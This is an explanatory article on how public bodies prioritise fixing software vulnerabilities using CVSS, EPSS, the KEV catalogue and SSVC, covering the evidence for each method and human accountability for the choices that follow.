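# Automated prioritisation of cybersecurity remediation in public bodies and human accountability for it

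## Why public bodies must choose which weaknesses to fix, and what it means to answer for the choice

Automated prioritisation of cybersecurity remediation is the use of scores, decision tables, scanners and AI models to decide the order in which an organisation repairs its known security weaknesses. A weakness, or vulnerability, is a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker can use. Remediation means removing the danger, usually by installing the maker's corrected version (a patch), and sometimes by changing a setting, disconnecting the machine or replacing it. Ministries, councils, hospitals and police forces generally know of more flaws than their staff can repair, so some repairs have to wait. Residents and patients bear much of the risk in the meantime, though they had no say in the order and usually cannot take their records elsewhere.

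### One vulnerability, from disclosure to verification

CVE-2026-1731 is a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. Greig (2026) reports in *Google*, a news report on research by Google's threat analysts, that an autonomous research agent called Hacktron AI found the flaw. Normally, the finder of a flaw tells the software's maker privately, the maker writes a patch, and the details become public at about the same time as the patch.

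The label is the flaw's entry in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public list that the US non-profit MITRE has run since 1999. The list has grown from 321 entries in that year to more than 300,000 (Rijo, 2026, *CVE*). A council can use the CVE number to match the maker's notice to its own scanner's output and to a government warning. Without a number, it has to do the matching by hand, and it may not hear of the flaw at all. In July 2026 the firm Searchlight Cyber announced a flaw in the core of WordPress, the website software, before the flaw had a number. The flaw was later numbered CVE-2026-63030, and attackers were using it by 20 July (Ullrich, 2026, *WordPress Exploitation Underway (CVE-2026-63030)*). Ullrich added that many flaws in WordPress plugins never get a number, so a queue built from CVE entries is incomplete.

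The next step is a severity score. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) turns the answers to a fixed set of questions into a number from 0 to 10. The questions cover whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, whether the attack needs a password or a careless click by a user, and how much the attacker can then read, alter or shut down. A score of 9.0 or more counts as critical. The organisation that submits the CVE entry, often the software's maker, can supply the score. Until April 2026 the US standards institute NIST added its own score to every entry in its National Vulnerability Database, but it no longer routinely does so when the submitter has already given one. NIST (2026) explained that submissions had risen 263% between 2020 and 2025, and that its staff could not keep up even after analysing a record of about 42,000 entries in 2025. It now labels entries outside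 its priority criteria "lowest priority" and schedules no immediate analysis of them, though it concedes that the criteria may miss some high-impact flaws. A public body that uses NIST's data to decide what to fix first is therefore relying partly on NIST's own priorities.

The council still has to find out whether it has the flaw, so it runs a scanner, a program that inspects machines and compares what it detects with the list of known vulnerabilities. Each match is called a finding and represents one vulnerability on one machine or service. Counts of findings are a poor guide to workload, because a single CVE in a web browser on 4,000 laptops produces 4,000 findings, which one automated update might clear overnight. The software company Oracle patched 1,449 vulnerabilities in its July 2026 round of updates alone (Carrier Management, 2026). Such totals are also a poor guide to workload,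 and Wilson (2026), in *Bug count sounds impressive... but means little*, objects to using them as a measure at all, since not all bugs are equally exploitable.

Someone then has to install the patch, and in the BeyondTrust case there was little time. Greig reported that Google's analysts saw one group of attackers using the flaw within four days of disclosure and five more groups within seven. On 13 February the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, the US government's list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. A KEV listing is good evidence that a flaw is dangerous, but it doesn't show whether attackers continue to use the flaw after it is listed. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), an annual study of security incidents, found that 991 of the 1,526 CVEs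 in the catalogue in February 2026 showed detectable exploitation in the preceding 12 months.

The last step is verification, in which a second scan checks whether the patched version is running on every affected machine. This scan does not show whether an attacker got in before the patch, and patching does not remove one who did. Attackers who used CVE-2026-1731 went on to steal data and install more malware, so a council that patched on the tenth day and closed the ticket could still have had an intruder in its systems.

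### Why repairs wait

A patch can break software that is currently working, so careful staff first test it on a copy of the system to check, for example, that the benefits software still exchanges data with the payments software. Installation often needs a restart, but a hospital cannot take its patient records offline on a weekday morning, and an emergency control room must run day and night. Old systems may have no patch, because the maker has stopped issuing them or because a costly medical device runs only on an outdated operating system. Fixing the weakness then means replacing the system, which needs a capital budget and perhaps a year of procurement. The staff who would do this work usually have other jobs too, such as keeping the network running.

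Verizon used data from more than 13,000 organisations to examine how they handled KEV-listed vulnerabilities, which it reasoned everybody has an incentive to fix. The organisations fully remediated 26% of the KEV-listed vulnerabilities found on their systems in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to full remediation rose from 32 days to 43. A vulnerability counts as fully remediated only if the organisation patched every instance, so one forgotten server makes it "partially remediated". But the share that organisations had not touched at all also grew, from 12% to 16%.

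These figures cover all sectors, and public bodies may do better or worse. They also come from organisations that scan their machines, so they probably overstate how well organisations do in general.

Verizon explains this mainly by limited capacity, and the evidence for that is fairly good. The median organisation had 16 KEV-listed vulnerabilities to deal with in 2025, up from 11 in 2024. In a separate dataset from one scanning company, individual detections rose from 68.7 million in 2022 to 527.3 million in 2025, while the number of organisations stayed about the same. Defenders in that dataset patched 63.7 million instances in 2025 before the flaw entered the KEV catalogue. This was 30% more than in 2024 but a smaller share of the total (12%, down from 17%). Stronger evidence is that between 60% and 70% of instances were still open seven days after detection in every year studied, whatever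 the volume and however mature the organisation. If organisations really cannot close more than 30% to 40% of instances in the first week, better management will not do much to raise that share, but they can still choose which instances to close first.

AI models that find flaws have since lengthened the list of weaknesses to fix. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic disclosed how quickly its Claude Mythos model could discover and exploit vulnerabilities, and many businesses mobilised immediately in response, according to *Six Months After Mythos, Here’s How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management* (Alspach, 2026). *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that one public tracker had counted 97,664 CVEs for the year by 14 November, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025, and that a researcher at the security company VulnCheck attributed most of what the company was seeing to AI-assisted searching.

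Analysts disagree about how much of this is dangerous. In June, forecasters at FIRST, an international association of security teams, said the number of flaws needing fast action had stayed flat while the total climbed, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000*. VulnCheck later estimated that attackers exploit a steady share of all CVEs, about 1.4%, Cornelißen reports. At that rate, the number of exploited flaws would double if the total doubled. Google's count also rose, though less steeply, from 127 exploited vulnerabilities in all of 2025 to 141 in the first eight months of 2026. On any of these accounts the dangerous fraction is small, so a body that cannot fix everything might still fix most of the flaws that matter if it can identify them.

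### Severity, likelihood and impact

Severity is how much an attacker could do with a flaw, and how easily, on a typical machine. Likelihood is the probability that someone will exploit the flaw within some period. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) forecasts this for the next 30 days. Impact is what the organisation and the people it serves would lose if that happened. A CVSS base score reflects effects on the affected machine, but it is the same whether that machine hosts a canteen menu or a child-protection register.

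Suppose a council has three findings. The figures are invented.

| Finding | Severity (CVSS) | Chance of a successful attack in 30 days | Loss if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated test server holding dummy data | 9.8 | 0.1% | £5,000 |
| Remote-access gateway facing the internet | 8.1 | 20% | £300,000 |
| Social-care case system, staff network only | 6.5 | 2% | £2,000,000 |

Ranked by severity, the test server comes first, then the gateway, then the case system. Ranked by likelihood, the order is gateway, case system, test server, and by impact it is case system, gateway, test server. A council that patches strictly by CVSS score therefore starts with the test server, which ranks last on both likelihood and impact. Alspach reports a milder version of this problem from practitioners, who say that a flaw on a web server already behind a protective firewall rule can wait, while a flaw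 on a machine with a public internet address needs attention at once.

Multiplying likelihood by impact gives an expected loss of £60,000 for the gateway, £40,000 for the case system and £5 for the test server, so the gateway goes first. But if the chance of an attack on the case system is 4% rather than 2%, its expected loss becomes £80,000 and the case system goes first. Few people could confidently defend 2% against 4%. The £2,000,000 impact figure is even less certain, because somebody had to put a price on the harm to children whose files leak. Scoring findings one at a time also misses how they combine. AI tools have made it easier to chain several flaws into one attack, as one of Alspach's interviewees points out, so a backlog of individually minor findings can add up to a serious one.

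### Coverage and efficiency

Two ratios describe how well a rule for choosing repairs performs. Let $S$ be the set of vulnerabilities that the rule selects and $E$ the set that attackers exploit. Then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|S \cap E|}{|E|} \qquad\qquad \text{efficiency} = \frac{|S \cap E|}{|S|}$$

Coverage is the share of exploited vulnerabilities that the rule selected for repair. Efficiency is the share of selected vulnerabilities that attackers did exploit. (Statisticians call these recall and precision.)

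If attackers exploit 1,400 of 100,000 vulnerabilities, repairing all 100,000 gives 100% coverage and 1.4% efficiency. Repairing 10,000 at random fixes about 140 of the exploited ones, for 10% coverage and the same 1.4% efficiency. A rule that selects 5,000, including 700 exploited ones, has 50% coverage and 14% efficiency. That is ten times the efficiency of random selection, but it still leaves 700 exploited vulnerabilities unrepaired. Loosening a rule generally raises coverage and lowers efficiency. How far to loosen it depends on how many repairs the staff can make and how much harm a missed repair would cause, neither of which is in the formulas for coverage and efficiency.

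Both ratios depend on knowing $E$, and nobody observes it completely. Greig cites a CISA figure of more than 67,000 new CVEs by late September 2026. At VulnCheck's rate of 1.4%, more than 900 of those would have been exploited, but Google's analysts counted 141 over nearly the same months, presumably because the two use different sensors and definitions. A rule that caught exactly Google's 141 would have perfect coverage by Google's count and about 15% by VulnCheck's. A supplier's claim of high coverage therefore means little until the buyer knows which list of exploited vulnerabilities it was measured against. The ratios also weigh every exploited vulnerability equally, so a miss on the case system counts the same as a miss on the test server.

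### What the tool does, and who answers for it

Tools differ in how much they leave people to decide. Some only inform, such as a scanner that lists findings with their scores and leaves the decision to staff. Others recommend what to do, by producing a worklist or advising that a gateway be patched by Friday, and a person accepts or rejects the advice. Some update systems act unless stopped, installing a patch overnight if no administrator has cancelled it. Other tools act alone, for instance by cutting a suspect machine off the network and notifying staff afterwards.

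The labels describe how a tool is designed to be used, and actual use can differ. If a scanner's list has 40,000 rows sorted by score and the team gets through 300 a month, the sort order determines which weaknesses the team deals with, although the tool is only meant to inform. A recommendation can also become a decision in practice through automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

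GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a technology assessment by the audit office of the US Congress, lists several policy options without endorsing any of them. One would require a human to authorise consequential actions that an AI system initiates. Another would restrict autonomous AI with unpredictable outputs in consequential functions until somebody has certified it. Either would help with a tool that shuts down a payroll server by mistake, but it is not obvious that either would help with a tool that ranks a dangerous finding nine-thousandth. In that case the tool initiates no action for a human to authorise.

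The person who does a task is often not the one accountable for it. Accountability is the duty of a named person or body to explain a decision, for example to an audit committee or a regulator, and to bear its consequences. A council can delegate the work to a contractor or to software. For example, a contractor's engineer may patch a machine that a scanner picked out, in an order that a supplier's model produced. Accountability is harder to delegate, because the contractor answers to the council under a contract, while residents hold the council responsible, and software cannot give evidence or bear consequences.

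That duty also covers the repairs nobody made. If a team has 5,000 findings and can fix 200 this month, choosing the 200 is also a decision to leave 4,800 open, whether or not anyone has looked at them. Much of this delay is sensible. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that, under the deadlines CISA set for federal agencies in June 2026, 60% of the vulnerabilities at one large agency could wait for the next system upgrade. But waiting exposes people to a risk in the meantime, and somebody with authority over the service can accept or refuse that risk.

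Risk acceptance is a formal, recorded decision by an authorised person to leave a vulnerability unrepaired, usually for a limited time. A useful record includes the system, the flaw, the reason for waiting, any interim protection (such as a firewall rule), a signature and an expiry date. Without an expiry date, a three-month exception can become permanent. If the decision isn't recorded at all, a considered deferral looks the same as neglect. In Verizon's data, organisations had patched some but not all instances of 58% of their KEV-listed vulnerabilities, and its analysts could not tell from the scans whether the organisations had valid risk-management reasons for stopping there or had simply failed to finish.

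## Forecasting attacks: the Exploit Prediction Scoring System

Ranking vulnerabilities by expected loss requires a likelihood of exploitation for each one, and few councils or hospitals could estimate thousands of these. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) provides an estimate for every published CVE, free and updated daily. A group of researchers, practitioners and companies hosted by FIRST, the association of security teams, develops EPSS, and the firm Empirical Security trains and runs the model. A public body only has to download the scores and match them to its findings by CVE number.

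### How the model works

The fullest public description of the system is *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023), which covers version 3. The model forecasts "exploitation activity", which the paper defines as any recorded attempt to use a flaw, even if the attempt fails or the target doesn't have the flaw. The records came from Fortinet, AlienVault, the Shadowserver Foundation and GreyNoise, which run intrusion detectors and honeypots (decoy machines that attract attacks). Most of these sensors raise an alert when traffic matches a signature, the known pattern of an attack on a particular CVE. Between July 2016 and December 2022, they recorded attempts against 12,243 of 192,035 published CVEs, or 6.4%. This is well above VulnCheck's estimate of 1.4%, presumably in part because the paper counts failed attempts.

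The model takes 1,477 inputs for each CVE, more than a thousand of which record which company made the software. Others cover the type of flaw, phrases in its description such as "remote attacker", its age, mentions on Twitter, KEV listing, and whether anyone has published exploit code. The inputs also include the metric values used to calculate the CVSS score, so EPSS already uses much of the information in CVSS. Published exploit code was the most influential group of inputs, and the most influential single input was the number of references in the CVE entry.

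The model is a set of decision trees. Each tree sorts CVEs into groups using yes-or-no questions, such as whether exploit code is public or whether the flaw is less than 90 days old, and assigns a prediction to each group. The first tree's predictions are crude, and each later tree is fitted to the errors that remain, for 65 rounds. Jacobs and colleagues trained the trees on one year of data ending in October 2022, scored every CVE using the information available on 1 December, and compared the scores with the exploitation attempts that sensors recorded over the next 30 days.

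Choosing repairs by forecast was much more efficient than choosing them by severity. Repairing every CVE with a CVSS score of 7 or more would have covered 82.1% of the exploited ones, but required repairing 58.1% of all published CVEs. Repairing those with an EPSS score of at least 0.088 would have achieved the same coverage with repairs to 7.3% of published CVEs.

Scores change daily because the inputs do. The model itself changes only with a new version, and Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* reports that version 3 lost a little accuracy over its two years. Version 4, from March 2025, added detections of malware and alerts from individual computers, and the sensors now record attempts to exploit about 12,000 CVEs a month. Version 5 has been current since 15 June 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that it scored 0.633 on a ranking measure where a random guess scores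 about 0.025 and a perfect model scores 1. Version 4 scored 0.514 on the same data.

The company that made this measurement also sells support for the model. The outside comparisons discussed below all used version 4 or earlier. Version 3 scored 0.779 on what appears to be the same measure, but the sensors, CVEs and dates were different, so this doesn't show that the newer versions are worse.

### What a 5% score means

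*EPSS → SSVC Intro*, from CERT/CC, a vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, gives FIRST's definition of EPSS as a daily estimate of the probability that somebody will observe exploitation activity over the next 30 days. If the model is well calibrated, sensors will detect exploitation activity within 30 days for about one in 20 of the CVEs that score 5% today.

FIRST also publishes a percentile for each CVE, which is easy to mistake for the probability. Most probabilities are so low that a modest one ranks high. In December 2022, a flaw with a probability of 8.8% ranked in the top 7.3% of all CVEs, so a dashboard that displays "93" for such a flaw is showing its percentile.

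Version 3 was well calibrated. Jacobs and colleagues report a Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, of 0.0162, which they call very low. Sensors recorded exploitation attempts against roughly 4% of CVEs that month, so a forecaster who gave every CVE a 4% chance would have scored about 0.04, more than twice the model's score.

The probability also refers to an attempt anywhere in the world. The scanner maker Tenable, discussing a 2024 study by FIRST and the Cyentia Institute, warns against assuming that a flaw exploited somewhere is exploited everywhere. To calculate its expected loss, a council needs the chance of a successful attack on that council. EPSS does not provide this, so multiplying an EPSS score by a local loss in pounds does not give the council's expected loss.

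### Spending a fixed budget of repairs

Suppose a hospital trust has 10,000 findings, attackers will target 200 of them, and staff can repair 500. If staff chose at random, they would repair about 10 of the 200. A rule that catches 40 has 20% coverage (40 of 200) and 8% efficiency (40 of 500). A rule that catches 130 has 65% coverage and 26% efficiency. It catches 90 more with the same number of repairs, but still misses 70. With the number of repairs fixed at 500, efficiency is coverage multiplied by 200/500, so the two rise and fall together. Even a perfect rule would reach only 40% efficiency, because only 200 findings will be targeted.

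Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, ran this kind of test on real data, also with a budget of 5%. They took CVEs published between 17 March and 31 December 2025, and a second group from the first quarter of 2026. For each CVE they reconstructed the CVSS and EPSS scores as they stood 30 days after publication, so that neither ranking used later information. They removed flaws already in the KEV catalogue, selected the top 5% by each score, and counted how many of those entered the catalogue in the following 180 days.

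| Group | Eligible CVEs | Selected by each rule | Later entered KEV | Caught by CVSS | Caught by EPSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March–December 2025 | 38,368 | 1,919 | 40 | 5 | 16 |
| January–March 2026 | 15,141 | 758 | 11 | 4 | 3 |

It looks as though EPSS won the first round and narrowly lost the second, but the CVSS counts depend heavily on how one breaks ties. CVSS has at most 101 possible values. In the 2025 group 241 CVEs scored above 9.8, and another 3,743 scored exactly 9.8 and competed for the remaining 1,678 places. Martinuz and Ceravolo gave those places to the CVEs published earliest, and they also worked out what other choices could have produced. Let $a$ be the number of later KEV entries above the tied block, $T$ the size of the block, $q$ the number of later KEV entries inside it, and $r$ the places left to fill. Then the number caught must lie between

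$$C_{\min} = a + \max\{0,\; r-(T-q)\} \qquad\text{and}\qquad C_{\max} = a + \min\{r,\; q\},$$

and a random draw from the block would catch $a + rq/T$ on average.

For 2025, $a=3$, $T=3{,}743$, $q=6$ and $r=1{,}678$. Depending on how ties were broken, CVSS could have caught from 3 to 9, with an average of 5.7. Even 9 is well short of the 16 that EPSS caught. For early 2026 the range is 1 to 5 and the average 2.6. CVSS caught 4 because three of the four relevant flaws in the tied block happened to come out before 11 February, where the budget ran out, so the result is closer to a draw than a win for CVSS. Eleven events are also too few to tell us much about whether EPSS has got worse.

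The ties also matter for accountability. In the 2025 group, the tie-break filled 87% of the places on the CVSS list. If a hospital's software sorts by CVSS score and then by, say, CVE number, a rule that perhaps nobody at the hospital chose determines most of its worklist. A manager who had to explain why one flaw scored 9.8 waited while another did not could not give a reason based on risk. EPSS barely has this problem, since its scores have many more decimal places and the tied groups at the cutoff contained between 1 and 19 CVEs.

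In 2025, 21 of the 40 flaws were on neither list. Merging the lists would have meant 3,570 repairs and caught the other 19. Doubling the EPSS budget to 10% would have meant 3,837 repairs and caught 20. So a team with spare capacity would have done about as well by going further down the EPSS list as by adding the top of the CVSS list.

### When the scores disagree

Scoring systems often rank the same vulnerabilities differently. In *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025) scored 600 Microsoft vulnerabilities with CVSS, EPSS, an academic exploitability index and SSVC, the decision tree described in the next section. Only five vulnerabilities were in the top 100 of all four systems, and agreement between every pair of systems was close to the level expected by chance.

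Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026), in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, looked for the same thing in a setting closer to public infrastructure. They reconstructed a network like the one behind the 2015 cyberattack on Ukraine's power grid, which cut electricity to as many as 225,000 customers, and collected 659 vulnerability records for its systems, of which 113 had complete scores. EPSS, extended to a one-year horizon, ranked the vulnerabilities much as IronMiner did, a commercial score that also estimates exploitation (rank correlation 0.77, where 1 means an identical order). Both agreed only moderately with CVSS, and SSVC agreed weakly with all three. Three of the six authors work for Lockheed Martin, which sells IronMiner. The study measures only agreement between scores. It used VulnCheck's catalogue of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited as an input to SSVC, but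 did not test the scores against it, so the study can't show which score was right.

A measure of severity and a forecast of attacks can be expected to disagree somewhat, and researchers differ on how to handle this. Hellsten and colleagues suggest a weighted sum of the scores, though they concede that the weights are subjective and leave the testing to later work. Koscinski and colleagues think averaging would amplify the noise, and would rather interpret the scores using what the organisation knows about its own systems.

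A third option is to apply the scores in sequence. Shimizu and Hashimoto (2025), in *Vulnerability Management Chaining*, first keep any flaw that is in the KEV catalogue or has an EPSS score of at least 0.088, then drop any of these with a CVSS score below 7. They tested this on 28,377 CVEs published between April 2022 and April 2023. Security companies publicly reported 90 of these CVEs as exploited. The chain had 85.6% coverage and 9.1% efficiency. Selecting everything with a CVSS score of 7 or more had 90% coverage and 0.5% efficiency, so the chain was 18 times as efficient with slightly lower coverage.

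In the study's own results, however, the KEV catalogue alone was a better rule than the chain. It had 86.7% coverage and 74.3% efficiency, which means about 105 repairs would cover 78 exploited flaws, whereas the chain needed roughly 850 repairs to cover 77. Adding EPSS to KEV captured seven more exploited flaws, but the CVSS step then removed eight, two of which Shimizu and Hashimoto suspect it should have kept.

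KEV's victory is partly an artefact of the test. They took the KEV and EPSS data from the last day of the period, when many of the attacks had already happened and CISA had already listed the flaws. Security companies' reports and the KEV catalogue also tend to cover the same incidents. The coverage of these rules looks very different when sensors supply the list of exploited flaws:

| Test | What counts as exploited | Coverage of CVSS ≥ 7 | Coverage of EPSS ≥ 0.088 | Coverage of KEV |
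|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobs and colleagues | Attempts recorded by sensors in December 2022 | 82.1% | 82% | 5.9% |
| Shimizu and Hashimoto | 90 flaws named in companies' reports | 90.0% | 48.9% | 86.7% |

EPSS performs best when tested on the kind of evidence it trains on, which is mass scanning and automated attempts. Its lead shrinks or vanishes when it is tested on a shorter list of confirmed attacks. Martinuz and Ceravolo's 2025 finding, though a single result from 40 events, is therefore probably the best evidence for EPSS, since they used KEV listings as the outcome and still found a clear advantage over CVSS.

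### Why low scores add up

If a body has $n$ vulnerabilities, each with probability $p$ of exploitation in the next 30 days, and the events are independent, the probability that at least one will be exploited is

$$1-(1-p)^n .$$

For 100 vulnerabilities, each with an independent 1% chance of being exploited, the probability that at least one is exploited is $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. Each score on its own seems to justify waiting. A risk acceptance that lists only the individual scores therefore understates the combined risk the signatory is accepting.

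The 63% figure assumes that the vulnerabilities are exploited independently, which is doubtful. Attackers often exploit flaws in the same product together, for instance because one attack tool bundles them. If the 100 vulnerabilities sit in ten products, and the ten flaws in each product are always exploited together or not at all, the chance of at least one exploitation falls to $1-0.99^{10}$, or about 10%, but any exploitation then involves at least ten flaws. If all 100 were always exploited together or not at all, the chance would be 1%. Dependence can also raise the chance, because attackers who have one reliable way in may not bother with a second. If no two flaws were ever both exploited, the chance would be higher than 63%. The expected number of exploited flaws is one in all these cases, so it is a safer figure to give a board than the probability.

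Two other mistakes are easier to make than the one about independence. A team may enter each finding into the formula instead of each CVE. A flaw with a 0.1% score on 4,000 laptops is one event with a 0.1% chance, but entering it 4,000 times produces 98%. A team may also forget that the scores are global. The 63% is the chance that someone, anywhere in the world, will try to exploit at least one of the 100 flaws. If attacks on each flaw had a one in 50 chance of reaching the council (an invented figure), the council's risk would be about 2% for the month.

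Low scores also add up over time. In their power-grid data, Hellsten and colleagues found a median EPSS score of 3%, which became 35% over a year. This calculation, which they call naive, assumes that the score stays constant and that each month is independent of the others. Attackers may well continue to ignore a flaw they have ignored for ten months. Still, a 30-day forecast is the wrong basis for a year-long exception.

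### Low scores before confirmed attacks

Koscinski and colleagues also checked EPSS against 1,226 entries in the KEV catalogue. Only 19.9% had reached a score of 0.5 before CISA listed them, and 22.4% had no score. They conclude that EPSS may not reliably predict exploitation.

The threshold explains part of this. When exploitation is rare, even a perfectly calibrated forecast will give low scores to many flaws that attackers later use. If 1,000 flaws each score 5%, about 50 will be exploited despite their low scores. Jacobs and colleagues got their best balance of coverage and efficiency at 0.36, and the cutoff of 0.088 was lower still. The sampling also puts EPSS at a disadvantage. Koscinski and colleagues looked up scores at the start of each month, so a flaw published on the 5th and listed on the 20th would count as having no score. No system that starts from published CVEs could have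 warned about flaws that attackers used before publication.

But part of the objection remains. Martinuz and Ceravolo avoided the threshold problem by using ranks, and EPSS still missed 24 of 40 flaws in 2025 and 8 of 11 in early 2026. The 2025 result, catching 40% of the flaws with 5% of the repairs, is eight times better than chance, but a team working only from the top 5% would have missed most of the flaws that CISA went on to list. Once a flaw is in the KEV catalogue, a low EPSS score is no reason to delay its repair, because a forecast adds little when attackers are already known to be using the flaw.

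EPSS scores can also change within weeks. CVE-2025-68613 scored 0.035 a week after its publication in December 2025 and 0.638 at 30 days, and CISA listed it in March. A council that checked the score only in the first week and filed the ticket under "low" would have missed the increase.

### Attacks that the sensors miss

Signature-based sensors detect only attacks for which someone has written a signature. The sensors in the version 3 data also sat mostly on public-facing parts of networks, and Jacobs and colleagues acknowledge that they were less suited to detecting attacks on medical devices, industrial controls or anything that requires physical proximity. They argue that the data plausibly represents mass exploitation. This defence is reasonable for a council's website but weaker for a hospital's infusion pumps or a water company's control system, where a score near zero may mean only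 that no sensors were monitoring for attacks. A police force or ministry that expects a targeted attack by a foreign state has a similar problem, since the attacker may use a flaw only a few times and never against a honeypot.

Version 4's malware and endpoint data presumably narrow the gap, though by how much is unclear. The sensors also overcount attacks, because they can't distinguish a researcher's harmless probe from a criminal's. Jacobs and colleagues believe, from experience and conversations with the data providers, that such harmless probes are a small share of the total.

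EPSS also gives no score to a flaw that has no published CVE entry. Akhoundali, Rietveld and Gadyatskaya (2026), in *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization*, found 1,603 CVEs with exploit code on the code-sharing site GitHub at least a day before the entry was published. Code for CVE-2024-25600, a flaw in a WordPress theme, appeared there on 20 February 2024, but the entry was not published until 4 June, so EPSS had no score for the flaw during those three and a half months.

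### Closed data and a model that is hard to explain

The first version of EPSS used 16 inputs and could fit in a spreadsheet, so anyone could see why a flaw scored as it did. Later versions are more accurate but much harder to follow. Akhoundali and colleagues object that the model is a black box whose data are not fully public. The data partners shared proprietary records on the understanding that only the resulting scores would be published.

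One partial answer is SHAP, a technique that splits a score into a baseline plus a contribution from each input, $\phi_0+\sum_i \phi_i$. With it, the model's operator can report how much public exploit code raised a particular score. This explains how the model produced the score but doesn't give a reason to believe it. The other partial answer is that FIRST archives every daily score, so Martinuz and Ceravolo could assess the model's performance without access to the model, and a national auditor could do the same.

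The second answer is probably more useful for public accountability. An official can record the score on the day of the decision, the cutoff in force, and how often flaws below that cutoff have later proved dangerous. This record is enough to defend a policy of following EPSS, but it does little to explain to a patient why the model gave a low score to the flaw that exposed her records.

Some of the inputs are public, which makes them easier to manipulate than secret ones would be. Version 5 counts the stars, forks and watches that exploit code collects on GitHub. Akhoundali and colleagues, who proposed a similar measure, counted each user once, but EPSS adds up the totals without checking for repeat users. They warn that attackers could buy fake stars for unimportant flaws to waste defenders' time. Attackers might also deliberately turn to low-scoring flaws as more defenders rely on EPSS.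 In 2023 Jacobs and colleagues knew of no evidence that attackers were doing either, and thought that the variety of sources would limit the effect of any one manipulation.

### What the score leaves out

Like a CVSS base score, an EPSS score is the same whatever machine the flaw is on. The model has no information about firewalls, what data a machine holds, or whether a body runs the software at all. Its developers never meant it to measure impact, so this is more a limit on its use than a defect, but somebody else has to assess impact. If a supplier sells a council a list sorted by EPSS as a list of "risks", the council has delegated a judgement about its own services to a model that has no information about them.

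The vulnerability records that EPSS relies on also have gaps. Version 3 took 1,299 of its 1,477 inputs (the vendor labels, flaw types and CVSS answers) from the National Vulnerability Database. Akhoundali and colleagues report that the database had marked 94,568 of 332,207 CVEs as deferred by February 2026, before NIST cut back its scoring in April. Since version 4, EPSS has used the CVE programme's own records as a backup.

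CVSS rankings depend on outside suppliers even more directly. In Martinuz and Ceravolo's 2025 group, 62.8% of the CVEs had a score from a source other than NIST, often the software's maker, and 17.6% had no usable score. Without the outside scores, the number of later KEV entries that CVSS caught fell from five to one in 2025 and from four to none in early 2026. A public body that ranks by CVSS therefore often relies on a supplier's assessment of its own product, and it should at least record who scored each vulnerability.

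### NIST's estimate of past exploitation

EPSS looks 30 days ahead. A body with an old unpatched flaw may also want to know whether attackers have used it already. Mell and Spring (2025), in *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a paper published by NIST, propose a metric for this, known as LEV. As the security company Greenbone explains, it turns the history of a CVE's EPSS scores into a probability that attackers have ever exploited it. In simplified form, with $p_1, p_2, \dots, p_k$ as the scores at the start of successive 30-day periods,

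$$\text{LEV} \approx 1-\prod_{i=1}^{k}(1-p_i).$$

A flaw that scored 5% in each of 12 periods gets $1-0.95^{12}$, or about 46%, even though its current score is still only 5%.

Mell and Spring suggest that the LEV metric could correct some inaccuracies in EPSS, which tends to score flaws too low when attackers have already used them. It could also help test how complete a list such as the KEV catalogue is. The sum of all CVEs' LEV values estimates how many have ever been exploited. If that estimate is far larger than the number on the list, the list is probably missing many.

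LEV applies the "at least one of many" formula to months instead of vulnerabilities. It has the same weakness, since exploitation in one month is hardly independent of exploitation in the next. It also has the same blind spots as EPSS. A vulnerability in a medical device that no sensor monitors will have a low EPSS score every month, and therefore a low LEV value. Mell and Spring say that measuring how well LEV performs would require data from industry. Without that check, a high value is a good reason to search a machine's logs for signs of an intruder, but a low value is not a good reason to skip the search.

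## Deadlines set by a decision table: the US federal directive of June 2026

A public body that uses CVSS or EPSS scores must still decide how soon its staff should fix a flaw with a given score. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) produces an action instead of a score. Staff answer a few multiple-choice questions about a flaw, and the combination of answers determines the action, such as "fix within 14 days". Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University proposed the method in 2019, and in June 2026 CISA used a version of it to set binding repair deadlines for US federal agencies.

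### Why use a decision tree instead of a score

Many different combinations of answers can produce a CVSS score of 7.5, so a manager who sees only the score can't tell what makes the flaw dangerous. Somebody must also choose cutoffs to turn the score into a deadline. With a decision tree, the answers explain the deadline. An official can say that staff had three days because attackers were using the flaw, the machine was reachable from the internet and the attack gave full control, and an auditor can check each of those claims separately. A tree also avoids the hard-to-justify weights needed to convert answers such as "partial" and "total" into numbers and add them up.

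"Stakeholder-specific" means that each organisation should judge a flaw by its own circumstances. CISA's guide to SSVC describes the goal as ranking repairs by the impact exploitation would have on the particular organisation. The guide's decision tree has four outcomes, from "Track" (keep watching the flaw and patch on the normal schedule) to "Act" (involve senior managers and patch as soon as possible). CISA's 2026 directive leaves out the tree's questions about how far the organisation's essential work depends on the affected product and how much an attack would harm the public.

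### The directive and what it replaced

In a bulletin of 10 June, CISA (2026) announced Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which requires federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and allows them to postpone low-risk ones. Federal law obliges agencies to comply with such directives. This one covers civilian agencies but not national security systems or certain military and intelligence systems, according to the copy of its text in Red Sky Alliance's *Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. CISA said it acted because attackers' use of AI may further shorten the time between the release of a patch and the first attacks.

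The directive revoked two earlier ones. One of these, Directive 19-02 of April 2019, covered systems reachable from the internet and set deadlines by CVSS score, giving agencies 15 days to fix critical flaws and 30 days for high-severity ones. Its predecessor had allowed 30 days for critical flaws, according to CISA's *BOD 19-02*.

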